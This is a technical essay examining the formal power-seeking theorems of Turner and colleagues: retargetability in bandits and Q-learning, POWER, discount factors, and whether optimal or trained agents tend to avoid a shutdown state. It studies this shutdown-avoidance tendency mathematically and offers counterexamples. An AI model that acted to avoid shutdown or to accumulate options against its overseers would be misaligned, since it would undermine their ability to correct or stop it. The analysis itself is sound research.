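The third condition requires that two different swaps never produce the same reward function. Suppose that R and R′ both favour A and that φᵢR equals φⱼR′. Then aᵢ and aⱼ would both have probability above one half under the same reward function, which is impossible. The learner is therefore 4-retargetable, so at least four times as many of the permuted reward functions favour B as favour A.

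The argument does not depend on ε, the step size or the number of trials, so it holds for a learner that stops after ten trials. It also holds for one that has not started training, which never favours A because it picks each arm with probability 1/5. Rewards can be random, provided that a swap exchanges the arms' whole reward distributions. With k arms in total and one of them in A, the result is (k − 1)-to-one. If A has two arms and B has five, B contains two separate pairs to swap with A, so the result is two-to-one.

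In the table rows with five arrangements to none, the learner is so unlikely to find a rewarded arm that B is ahead even under the arrangement that rewards A's arm. More training makes the learner more likely to get what its reward function rewards, and the count falls towards its guaranteed minimum.

### What makes a learner symmetric

Imagine a complete record of one training run, and exchange the names of two arms everywhere in it, including in the rewards. The learner is symmetric if the renamed run is always exactly as likely as the original. The Q-learning update uses only numbers, so renaming doesn't affect it. The rest of the algorithm has to meet three requirements:

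- All arms start with the same value.
- Ties are equally likely to go to any of the tied arms, both during training and when the final policy is read from the table.
- Random moves treat all arms alike.

Bandit researchers often make this kind of assumption. *On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (2022) calls an algorithm symmetric if its choices depend only on the arms' reward distributions, not their order. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) assumes only that the algorithm treats optimal arms with identical distributions equally. This weaker assumption is enough to show that, early in training, a learner plays each inferior arm on average at least half as often as an optimal one.

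Turner and Tadepalli state their five-arm result for "any action-value initialization", which is too broad. Suppose that every arm pays 0, A's arm starts at 0, the other four start at −100 and ε is 0.005. The learner starts with A's arm and keeps choosing it at least until it makes a random move. The probability that it makes no random move in 100 trials is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so it settles on A's arm at least that often. Permuting a constant reward function doesn't change it, so its orbit has only one member, for which the learner favours A's arm. The procedure therefore isn't retargetable, and the four-to-one count fails. The error in the proof is the claim that "a symmetry argument" gives each arm a probability of 1/5, because unequal starting values break the symmetry.

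With the same settings, a reward of 1 on a single arm gives a worse result than constant rewards do. The learner still makes no random move in 61% of runs, whichever arm has the reward, so all five arrangements favour A.

More exploration doesn't fully solve the problem. If the starting values stay unequal, ε is raised to 0.1, and two arms give a reward of 1 while the other three give 0, there are ten possible arrangements. In the four where A's arm is one of the two that give 1, the learner usually finds that arm first and sometimes never finds the other, so it ends with A's arm about 54% of the time. The other six arrangements favour B, so the count is six to four, whereas a four-to-one tendency would need at least sixteen to four.

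Longer training shrinks A's advantage in those four arrangements towards zero but never removes it. In the limit the arrangements become ties and the four-to-one tendency holds, but the tendency fails after any finite number of trials. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure approaches another that has an n-to-one tendency as it runs longer, it will have the tendency too after some finite time, "under rather mild conditions". The example shows that these conditions have to deal with ties.

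Uneven tie-breaking can have the same effect as uneven starting values. Suppose all entries start at −100 and the code uses the common shortcut of giving every tie to the first arm on the list. If A's arm comes first and all rewards are equal, the learner nearly always ends with A's arm, whatever ε is.

Some sensible algorithms are asymmetric by design. *The Simulator* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht, 2017) describes one that samples the first arm until it can tell whether that arm is the best, then moves on to the second, and so on. It may well find the right answer eventually, but if someone stops it early, it will have no samples from the later arms.

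Any bandit algorithm becomes symmetric if we shuffle the arms' labels at random, run the algorithm on the shuffled arms and translate its answer back. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) uses this method in a proof. Even the stubborn rule from Pac-Man becomes symmetric, since it then picks every outcome equally often. A programmer who shuffled the arms before each training run would therefore get the four-to-one tendency from any bandit algorithm that always ends with one arm.

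### More than one state

In an environment with several states, a renamed run may be impossible. In the five-room house, for example, the closet is one step from the doorway, and the kitchen and garden are both two steps away, through the hall. Swapping the names of the kitchen and the garden turns each possible run into another possible run, as long as "left" and "right" in the hall are also swapped. But swapping the closet and the garden turns "doorway, closet" into "doorway, garden", which is impossible because the garden is two steps from the doorway.

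In general, the relabelling must preserve the transitions. It must keep the start state fixed, and each action in a state must have a matching action in the relabelled state that leads to the relabelled next states with the same probabilities. If the learner also meets the three requirements for bandits in every state, each run has an equally likely counterpart under the permuted rewards. Without such a relabelling, we can't use symmetry to compare the learner's chances of the two outcomes.

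With rewards of 4, 0 and 5 in the five-room house, the greedy learner that starts from zeros and breaks ties at random usually ends up in the closet under four of the six arrangements. If the doorway instead has three doors, leading straight to the closet, the kitchen and the garden, the same learner with the same rewards settles on whichever room with a positive reward it finds first. It then ends up in the closet at most half the time under each of the six arrangements. The learner treats actions evenly in both houses, so the difference comes from the layout.

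*Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) extends the idea of a symmetric algorithm to several states by permuting the actions separately in each state and at each step of a run. This stops the learner from preferring an action because of its name. But permuting the actions doesn't change where the rooms are, so the closet is still easier to find than the garden.

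The same difficulty arises in environments other than this house. Suppose that only one route leads to each ending, and that one first step leaves two endings reachable while another leaves one. A relabelling that preserves transitions and swaps an ending of the first branch with the ending of the second would also have to swap the branches, which it cannot do because they have different numbers of endings. So in environments of this kind, the exact symmetry behind the bandit proof is missing whenever one first step keeps more options open than another, and a proof about option-keeping has to rely on something weaker.

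### Turner's criterion for training processes

Turner's post offers a weaker condition, an inequality in place of the exact equality. Let p(X | R) be the probability that training on R produces a policy that reaches an outcome in X. This probability covers everything random about training, including any settings that the programmer draws at random. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, that φ₁, …, φₙ are the swaps that turn A into those copies, and that the set of allowed reward functions contains every permutation of its members. The criterion requires that, for every allowed R and every swap,

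p(A | R) ≤ p(φᵢA | φᵢR)

The criterion requires that if the reward moves from A to one of its copies in B, training reaches that copy at least as often as it reached A before. This implies an n-to-one tendency towards B. A symmetric bandit learner meets the criterion with equality. Training can also be biased, as long as the bias helps the copies in B.

The greedy robot in the five-room house fails this test. If the closet has a reward of 5 and the garden has a reward of 4, the robot ends up in the closet with probability 5/6. After those two rewards are swapped, it reaches the garden with probability only 1/6.

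The criterion as Turner stated it needs one more assumption when training can also end outside both A and B. Suppose the earlier Pac-Man rule, which favours death in three orders of the rewards and the fruit in the other three, has a fourth possible ending whose reward it ignores. In the orders that favour death, death has a probability of 40%, each fruit 5% and the fourth ending 50%. In the others, each fruit has 40%, the fourth ending 20% and death 0%. Swapping death's reward with that of either fruit turns a 40% chance of death into a 40% chance of that fruit, so the inequality always holds. Yet half of the arrangements favour death and half favour the fruit, a ratio of one-to-one instead of two-to-one.

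If A and B cover every possible ending, this cannot happen, for the same reason as in the five-armed bandit. A favoured A has more than half of the probability, and two separate copies cannot both have that much. For other cases, Turner and Tadepalli add a condition in their later paper. When a reward function favours B, swapping A with one copy must not lower the chance of reaching any of the other copies. The example violates this condition because one of these swaps cuts the other fruit's chance from 40% to 5%.

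The criterion treats training as a black box, so it does not explain why a particular algorithm would satisfy the inequality. Researchers have to establish that separately for each algorithm and environment. Turner suggested testing the inequality in simulation. Researchers cannot try every reward function, but they can train on many, permute the rewards and check whether the learned policies change accordingly. The inequality is likely to fail where training finds the outcome in A much more easily than its copies in B.

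## Hard-to-reach outcomes and limited exploration

The proof for bandits requires a learner that finds every outcome equally easily, and Turner's post also describes a case where the learner does not. The outcomes are again Up, Right and Down, and A contains only Down, but there are now a trillion actions. Two lead to Right, and the rest are split evenly between Up and Down.

A learner that makes a million random tries finds Right with probability

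1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻¹²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.000002

or two in a million. It would need about 350 billion tries for an even chance. A better search method would hardly help, since a learner that never repeats an action still covers only a millionth of the list. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) proves a general version for noisy rewards. If one of M actions pays more on average and the others are all alike, any method needs a number of samples proportional to M to identify it reliably.

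Turner's training criterion requires that when the reward moves from Down to an outcome in B, training reaches that outcome at least as often as it reached Down before. Swapping Down with Up meets the criterion because the same number of actions lead to each, but swapping Down with Right violates it because the learner's success rate drops from almost 100% to two in a million.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary for a two-to-one tendency, so when it fails, the arrangements still have to be counted. Suppose one outcome has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and all table entries start at −100. If Right has the reward of 1, the learner almost always ends with Up or Down, equally often. Its tiny chance of finding Right puts B ahead by 50.0001% to 49.9999%, so the count is still two-to-one. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the count is three to three. The learner nearly always ends with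 the better of Up and Down, whatever the reward for Right, and Down is better than Up in three of the six arrangements.

### POWER for an agent that cannot find every action

Turner and colleagues had already met this problem in their work on optimal policies. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the best expected return from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the return into something like a reward per step. An appendix to the paper notes that this definition can give odd results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win.

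In their example, the number of actions available in the start state is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half of these actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn how to reach the first, second and fifth endings, but will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

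For such an agent, they replace the optimal policy with a function called "pol". Informally, it takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the best policy the agent knows about. POWER then averages the value of that policy. The table gives the results as γ approaches 1, for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such draws is n/(n + 1) on average.

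| What the agent can do | Start | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reach the three common endings | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Reach all five endings | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Going right keeps more options open in principle, but an agent that knows only the common endings has more POWER on the left. The first column also shows that an agent can gain POWER by learning, without moving. The definition takes "pol" as an input, so it doesn't determine what a given training process will produce.

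### One reward among a million endings

A larger example shows the difference between how many reward functions favour B and how strong the effect is. Going left ends the run at once, in the only ending in A. Going right leads into a binary tree, where the learner makes 20 more two-way choices and finishes in one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, endings. B consists of all the endings in the tree. One of the 1,048,577 endings has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0. An optimal policy goes right unless the reward is on the left.

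The learner uses epsilon-greedy tabular Q-learning with ε = 0.1. All Q-values start at zero, ties go to either action with equal probability, and the step size and discount factor are both 1. Training lasts 1,000 runs.

If the reward is on the left, the learner finds it within a few runs and learns to go left. If the reward is in the tree, the learner has to make 21 correct choices in a row to find it. All the entries it has seen are zero, so each choice is a coin toss and a run succeeds with probability 2⁻²¹. Over 1,000 runs the chance of ever finding the reward is about 0.048%. A learner that hasn't found it still has a table full of zeros and goes right half the time. Even if every learner that found the reward went right afterwards, the total would be

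0.5 × 0.99952 + 0.00048 ≈ 0.5002

The true figure is lower because finding the reward once isn't enough. As in the five-room house, the first success raises only the last entry on the path. The learner has to reach that entry's state again on a later run to raise the entry one step earlier. The reward's effect moves back at most one step per run, so it takes at least 21 runs to reach the start.

The first success takes 2²¹ runs on average, the next step back takes 2²⁰, then 2¹⁹, and so on down to 2. The expected total is 2²² − 2, or about 4.2 million runs, and passing the reward back takes almost exactly half of them. The chance that the whole process finishes within 1,000 runs is below 10⁻²⁸.

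So wherever the reward is in the tree, the learner goes right with a probability that exceeds one half by less than 10⁻²⁸. Each of these 1,048,576 arrangements favours B, and only one, which rewards the left ending, favours A. The ratio is more than a million to one, as it is for optimal policies, but when the reward is in the tree, the learner is almost equally likely to go left or right. Averaged over all the arrangements, it goes right slightly less than half the time, because the one arrangement that favours A outweighs the tiny advantages in all the others combined.

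The count applies only to this orbit. If every ending gives a reward of 1, the orbit has only one member, and the learner almost always goes left, because the left ending's reward is received after one step, while the tree's reward takes many updates to affect the value estimates at the start.

In some environments, the order of the updates greatly affects how quickly Q-learning finds the right values. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) tested undiscounted Q-learning on problems in which only reaching a target counts. In one problem, "firewire", the target is 76 steps from the start. Every run reached it, but after 280 million samples the ordinary version still valued the start at 0, when the true value was 1. A second version, which stored each run and applied its updates from the end back to the start, had the exact value within 215 samples.

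In the tree, reverse updates would carry the reward to the start after one success, so the chance of going right would then be the full 0.5002. The expected training time would only halve, because the learner would still have to find the reward by luck.

### A cost per step reverses the count

Designers often add a small penalty for each step so that a program doesn't take more steps than it needs. Suppose every action in the tree example has a penalty of 0.001, wherever the reward is. The penalties for a full trip through the tree total 0.021, far less than the reward of 1, so the optimal policies stay the same.

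The learner's behaviour changes within a few runs. After its first try, "left" has a value of −0.001 and stays there. "Right" also falls to −0.001 at first, because the untried actions beyond it still have a value of zero. Once the learner has tried both branches at the top of the tree, each of those has a value of −0.001 too, and the next trip lowers "right" to −0.002, below "left". Only the reward can raise it again. In 1,000 runs the learner sees at most 1,000 of the 1,048,576 endings, so it finds the reward less than 0.1% of the time. Otherwise it learns to go left, because that loses the least.

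| Reward for each step | Chance of going right when the reward is in the tree | Favour B / favour A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | below 0.1% | 0 / 1,048,577 |
| 0 | 50%, plus less than 10⁻²⁸ | 1,048,576 / 1 |
| +0.001 | above 99.9% | 1,048,576 / 1 |

A small bonus has the opposite effect, because a trip through the tree collects it 21 times. The bottom two rows have the same count, although one learner goes left or right with equal probability and the other almost always goes right. The size of the penalty or bonus hardly matters with this step size. A penalty of one billionth would also reverse the count, and so would a rule that breaks every tie in favour of "left".

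A penalty on each step can also help a learner explore. Researchers had earlier concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge can take exponentially long to find a goal. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the search becomes tractable if each action carries a penalty, or if the starting values are changed suitably. A penalty makes every action the learner has tried look worse than one it hasn't, so inside the tree the learner heads for untried branches. But the tree has about two million states, so even an efficient search would need far more than 1,000 runs, and the exit on the left gives the learner an easy way to stop searching.

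### What better exploration can change

Recent work on sparse rewards mostly tries to replace random exploration with more directed methods. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that the tree illustrates: epsilon-greedy exploration is unlikely to find a reward in a reasonable time when the path to it is long and specific.

Random exploration is still often good enough. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) found that a learner can solve many environments by estimating how well random play does after each action and then looking at most a few steps ahead. The experience needed grows exponentially only with the length of this lookahead, called the "effective horizon". The method does badly on the tree because random play after going right earns the reward only once in 2²⁰ runs, so the learner needs about a million trips just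 to detect that "right" is worth more than "left".

Other methods add information. *DISCOVER* (2025) analyses a learner that works towards a distant target through intermediate goals. The number of stages in its bound grows with the distance to the target, assuming that reaching one goal brings nearby goals within range. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) uses a single demonstration to set some of the starting values in a Q-table, which keeps exploration close to the demonstrated path. This helps if the designer knows roughly where the reward is, but it also makes the learner harder to redirect, because a permutation moves the reward but not the demonstration.

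### What holds in the limit

The tree stops being a problem with unlimited training. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the Q-table converges to the optimal values under the conditions that Sutton and Barto report. They also assumed bounded rewards and a separate table entry for each state and action. They noted that in random environments, no method could guarantee an optimal policy without trying every action in every state infinitely often.

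Their proof uses an imaginary card game. Each step of the learner's experience is written on a card and added to the top of a deck, and the bottom card lists the starting values. To play an action in some state, the player searches down the deck for the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to the card's next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. If the player reaches the bottom card, the game ends and the player receives the starting value.

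Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q-table always exactly matches the optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment. The chance of getting near the bottom within any fixed number of moves also goes to zero, so the starting values stop mattering.

They proved this for discount factors below 1 and sketched an extension to undiscounted problems where every run must end, such as the tree. An epsilon-greedy learner meets the condition on tries there, because each run starts afresh and every path has some chance of being taken. A step size of 1 breaks the usual conditions but does no harm when rewards and transitions are deterministic. The purely greedy robot in the five-room house fails the condition on tries.

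As the values converge, the greedy policy also becomes optimal, because the errors in the table become smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) states that a discounted learner's greedy policies are optimal from some finite time onwards, apart from ties. Chang and Bansal proved the same for their undiscounted problems.

The known guarantees on speed are very weak when some states are hard to reach:

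- Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, derived a bound on the error that shrinks like 1/t^(R(1 − γ)) after t steps, when the exponent is below one half and γ is above one half. R is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common one. Under random play in the tree, R is 2⁻²⁰. With γ at 0.9, halving the bound would multiply the training time by 2 to the power of about ten million.
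- Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, studied a smoothed form of epsilon-greedy exploration, and knew of no finite-time analysis of the exact form. Their rate contains the factor (ε/number of actions)^r, where r is at least the number of steps needed to get between the two states furthest apart. If each ending in the tree leads back to the start, r is at least 41, because getting from one half of the tree to an ending in the other half can take 19 steps down to an ending, one back to the start and 21 to the new ending. With ε at 0.1 the factor is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁴, so the bound is of no use before some 10⁵³ steps.

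These are worst-case bounds, and the learner in the tree needs only about four million runs. But a designer can't predict from convergence in the limit what will happen after a realistic amount of training.

Turner and Tadepalli conjectured, but did not prove, that a tendency in the limit also appears after some finite time. They hoped this would close the gap for value iteration, a method that calculates optimal values step by step from known transitions. If the conjecture is true, value iteration that starts from random values and runs for long enough would still tend to produce power-seeking policies.

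The conjecture is easy to prove for a single orbit without ties. An orbit has finitely many members, and for each one the probabilities of A and B approach different limits. So for each member there is a finite time after which the probability with the higher limit stays higher. After the longest of these times, this holds for the whole orbit.

In the tree with one reward and no step cost, the count favours B after only 21 runs. Before the 21st run, the reward cannot have travelled back to the start, so every arrangement with the reward in the tree is an exact tie and only the arrangement that favours "left" counts. After the 21st run, there is a 2⁻²³¹ chance that the learner found the reward on its first run and passed it back without a miss. This tiny chance breaks the ties and makes the count a million to one in favour of B, about four million runs before the learner can be expected to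 go right for the reward.

There may be no single training time that works for all orbits, even without ties. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner in the five-room house has value estimates that start at zero, a step size of 0.5, ε of 0.1 and no discounting, and the rewards are 0, 4 and a number slightly above 4. In the limit, the learner favours the closet only when it has the highest reward, which happens in two of the six arrangements. But the learner finds the closet more easily, and it can't distinguish two nearly equal rewards until its estimates of both are accurate enough. Until then, it usually goes to the closet whenever the reward there is 4 or more, so four arrangements favour A and two favour B. However long training lasts, some difference between the rewards is small enough to produce this result. Restricting the conjecture to a finite list of reward functions without ties would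 avoid the problem, because the longest time needed for any of them would be enough for all.

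## A corridor before a choice and the effect of the discount factor

With unlimited training, an agent can find a distant reward, but distance also affects which policy is optimal. Because of discounting, a choice far ahead may have little effect on the return. Varying the distance in an environment shows how much this weakens the tendency to favor the larger set of outcomes.

From the start state, an agent can go left or right. Left leads in one step to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Right leads into a corridor of m states where it can only move forwards. The last corridor state has k doors, each to a different absorbing state. A contains the ending on the left, and B contains the k endings on the right. An agent in an absorbing state keeps collecting that state's reward. The start state's reward is the same for every policy, so the counts below exclude it.

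### Independent uniform rewards

Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Let x be the reward of the left ending, c₁ to cₘ the rewards in the corridor, and M the highest reward behind the k doors. Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ keeps their order and gives

Left: x

Right: (1 − γ)(c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵐ⁻¹cₘ) + γᵐM

The weights on the corridor rewards add up to 1 − γᵐ, and the weight on M is γᵐ. So the value of going right is a weighted average of rewards, and it lies between 0 and 1. Call it y. Because x is uniform and independent of y, the chance that x is below y is simply y, and the overall chance that going right is optimal is the average of y. A corridor reward averages 1/2, and the highest of k uniform rewards averages k/(k + 1), so

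P(Right is optimal) = (1 − γᵐ)/2 + γᵐ · k/(k + 1) = 1/2 + γᵐ(k − 1)/(2(k + 1))

The agent can't choose its corridor rewards, so on average they are no better than the reward on the left. All of Right's advantage comes from the choice at the end, and the factor γᵐ shrinks that advantage. The table gives the probability for nine doors.

| Corridor length m | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
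| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Adding doors can't compensate for a long corridor. With ten corridor states and γ = 0.9, increasing the number of doors to a million raises the probability only from 64% to 67%.

An early version of the paper by Turner and colleagues gives probabilities that match the smallest case, which has one corridor state and two doors. The single ending is optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6, and each of the other two endings is optimal with probability (3 + γ)/12.

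These probabilities depend on the rewards being uniform. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below r is r², the average reward is 0.667, but half of all rewards are above 0.707. The left ending's reward is a single draw, while a long corridor gives something close to the average, so a short-sighted agent will more often do better on the left. With m = 10 and k = 9, Right is optimal with probability 46% at γ = 0.5, 59% at γ = 0.9 and 85% at γ = 0.99. The early version of the paper contains a general theorem that the layout alone doesn't always determine which of two actions is more likely to be optimal. In its example, two actions are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards, but under the r² distribution one is better than the other with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is at most 54%.

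### One rewarded state

Suppose that one state has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. With m = 10 and k = 9, there are 20 places for the reward. If the reward is at the left ending, going left is optimal. In the other 19 cases, only going right earns anything, so it is optimal. In general, going right is optimal for m + k of the m + k + 1 placements, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Discounting does not affect this count because it only shrinks rewards and never turns a positive return into zero. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 behind one of the doors is worth as much as a reward of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, on the left. But the result depends on the other rewards being exactly zero, since a reward of 0.002 on the left would make going left optimal.

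With uniform rewards, the agent often has to choose between a moderate reward now and a better one later. Suppose the left ending has a reward of 0.5, one ending on the right has 1 and every other state has 0. Going left is worth 0.5 and going right is worth γ¹⁰, so the optimal first step changes from left to right when γ passes 0.933. Turner and colleagues call this an optimal policy shift. The early version of their paper shows that it can happen in a deterministic environment exactly when some reward function makes the agent choose between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. The corridor meets this condition, but the agent never faces that choice when only one state is rewarded.

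A short-sighted agent can have the same optimal policies as a far-sighted one if its rewards are different. Turner proves in his thesis that if a set of policies is optimal for some reward function at one discount factor, it is also optimal at any other discount factor for a suitably altered reward function. The construction keeps every state's value the same and solves for the rewards that produce those values. In the last example, going right is optimal at γ = 0.99. To keep it optimal at 0.9, the construction (after rescaling) leaves the endings' rewards unchanged and adds rewards along the corridor, rising from 0.82 in the first state to 0.90 in the last. The new reward function is not a permutation of the old one, so it belongs to a different orbit. A lower discount factor therefore doesn't rule out any policy, but it changes how many reward functions in an orbit favour each one.

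### More rewards, and a single penalty

With several equal rewards, the share of placements in which Left is optimal depends on the number of rewards but still not on the discount factor. Suppose q of the 20 states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. If the left ending is one of the q, going left earns the highest possible return. Going right can match it only if all ten corridor states and at least one ending on the right are also rewarded, which takes at least 12 rewards, counting the left ending. So for any q up to 11, Left is optimal in exactly q/20 of the placements, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Right is optimal in 75% of placements with five rewards and in 45% with eleven.

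A single penalty reverses the tendency completely. Suppose one state has a reward of −1 and the others have 0.

| Where the penalty is | Placements | Optimal first step |
|---|---|---|
| Left ending | 1 | Right |
| Corridor | 10 | Left |
| One of the nine endings on the right | 9 | Either |

If the agent goes right, it can avoid a penalty behind one door by choosing another door, but it can't avoid a penalty in the corridor. The count is ten to one in favour of the smaller set of outcomes, and it is again the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. A theorem stating that larger sets have an advantage at every discount factor would be false here, so any such theorem needs a condition that excludes the corridor.

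### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues state that condition in terms of visit distributions. The visit distribution of a policy from a given start state is a list with one number for each state:

f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s after t steps)

A policy's visit distribution f gives, for each state s, the total discounted time f(s) that the agent spends in s. The policy's return is the sum of f(s) × R(s) over all states, so the return depends on the policy only through f. The entries of f always add up to 1/(1 − γ).

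At γ = 0.9, this total is 10. Going left gives 1 for the start state and 9 for the left ending. Going right gives 1 for the start state, values falling from 0.90 to 0.35 across the ten corridor states, and 3.14 for the chosen ending. The nine visit distributions on the right differ only in which ending has the 3.14.

POWER can be calculated from the same lists, because the best value attainable from a state is the highest return of any visit distribution available there. Turner and colleagues show that if the agent has to pass through ℓ forced steps before it reaches a state s′, its POWER at the beginning is

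(1 − γ^ℓ) × (average reward) + γ^ℓ × POWER(s′)

In the corridor with nine doors and uniform rewards, the last corridor state has a POWER of 0.9. The first corridor state is nine steps earlier, so at γ = 0.9 its POWER is 0.65. The left ending has a POWER of 0.5, the lowest possible value, because the agent has no choices there.

The discount factor can also change which of two states has more POWER. In an example from the early version of the paper, one state leads through a single forced step to three endings, and another leads directly to two. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 1/2 + γ/4 and the second's is 2/3, so the first has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3.

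The final version of the paper uses a slightly richer environment with eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down permanently or enter either a left or a right room. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can't leave a room once it enters. In the right room, it can stay in either inner state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one inner state and must return there immediately from the other. With uniform rewards, the formulas are as follows.

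| State | POWER | As γ → 0 | As γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entrance of the left room | 1/2 + 1/(6(1 + γ)) | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Entrance of the right room | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A very short-sighted agent cares only about the next state, and each entrance offers a choice of two. A far-sighted agent loses reward in the left room if the inner state where it can't stay has the higher reward, because the best it can do is alternate between the two inner states.

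### Results for every discount factor

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. If the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of those available from the other, then in every orbit the first state has more POWER at least as often as it has less. Visit distributions that are never strictly the best don't count. Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to two actions, comparing both their POWER and their chance of being optimal. The POWER result also requires that the agent can't return to the fork after taking the action with fewer options, and the optimality result requires that no third action leads into either branch. Both propositions hold for every γ from 0 to 1.

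A copy here means a relabelling of states, as it did for Pac-Man's outcomes. But visit distributions cover the whole path, so the relabelled branch has to match step by step. The two rooms in the eight-state environment match in this way. Swapping each state of the left room with its counterpart on the right turns every visit distribution for the left room into one for the right room. The right room also lets the agent stay in the second inner state, an option the left room lacks. So at every discount factor, at least as many permutations make the right room optimal over the left as the reverse.

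The corridor fails the test even if it has only one state. Relabelling can move the 9 in Left's visit distribution to another state but can't split it into smaller numbers, and no policy on the right has a 9 for any one state. The ten-to-one count for a single penalty shows that the conclusion can fail too.

Making the left branch worse, by adding a ten-state corridor like the one on the right before its single ending, restores the guarantee. The two corridors can now swap places, and the left ending can swap with any ending on the right, so Proposition 6.9 applies at every γ. With one penalty, Right is better for eleven placements (ten in the left corridor and one on the left ending), and Left is better for the ten in the right corridor. The guarantee is only one-to-one, despite the nine doors, because all nine routes on the right share one corridor and so don't form separate copies.

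Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument that AI systems will seek power, applies the result for every discount factor to the shutdown state in the eight-state environment and concludes that entering either room tends to be optimal over shutting down at any γ. But an agent that shuts down is in its final state after one step, while an agent that enters a room spends that step in the entrance, so the visit distributions don't match as the result requires. The conclusion is also false for the left room. With a penalty of −1 on one of the eight states and γ strictly between 0 and 1, the left room does better if the penalty is on the shutdown state, and shutting down does better if it is on the left room's entrance or on the inner state where the agent can stay. The other five placements are ties, so shutting down does better in two placements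 and the left room in one. Thorstad does note in a footnote that the original paper's claim about shutdown rests on a different result, without discounting.

### Average reward

That different result concerns an agent that maximises long-run average reward. Such an agent gives no weight to states it passes through only once. Only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters, and Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. The corridor has ten such distributions, because the agent can end up spending all its time in the left ending or in any one of the nine endings on the right.

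Under Theorem 6.13, if one set of recurrent state distributions contains a copy of another, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The remaining distributions must not share states with either set, ignoring any distributions that are never strictly the best. The corridor meets these conditions at any length, because swapping the left ending with any ending on the right gives a copy. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post that predates the final version of the paper, also explains that without discounting, the paths to the final states no longer have to match.

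Corollary 6.14 has an even weaker condition. It applies to a single state where the agent can stay forever, as long as the agent could reach another such state instead. Average-optimal policies then tend not to end up in the first state, though they may pass through it. For example, a robot that could stand still in the middle of a room will tend not to stand there forever, but it may well cross that spot. If the agent can't leave the state, tending not to end up there means tending not to enter it, which is how Turner and colleagues reach their conclusion about shutdown.

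Both results guarantee only a one-to-one tendency. Turner and Tadepalli strengthened them in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They prove in Theorem D.11 that if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, the tendency is n-to-one. Corollary D.12 applies this to states in which the agent can stay. If at least n times as many such states are outside a given set as inside it, average-optimal policies have an n-to-one tendency to end up outside.

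In the eight-state environment, the agent can stay in four states: the shutdown state, one inner state on the left and two on the right. Three of the four avoid shutdown. If ties count as optimal, avoiding shutdown is therefore average-optimal for at least three quarters of each orbit, up from at least half. In the corridor with nine doors, the tendency is nine-to-one, so the guaranteed share of each orbit is 90%. The formula for uniform rewards approaches the same value as γ approaches 1.

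| Result | What has to match | Rewards | Corridor with nine doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 | Whole visit distributions | Discounted, any γ | Does not qualify |
| Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 | Long-run behaviour | Long-run average | At least one-to-one |
| Theorem D.11 and Corollary D.12 | Long-run behaviour, n times over | Long-run average | At least nine-to-one |

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees in which only the final outcomes have utilities, so an agent in such a tree would be indifferent to the length of the corridor.

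Counting final states has its own weakness, because the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the left ending in the corridor became 90 such states, Corollary D.12 would give a ten-to-one tendency to end in Dreamland rather than behind the nine doors.

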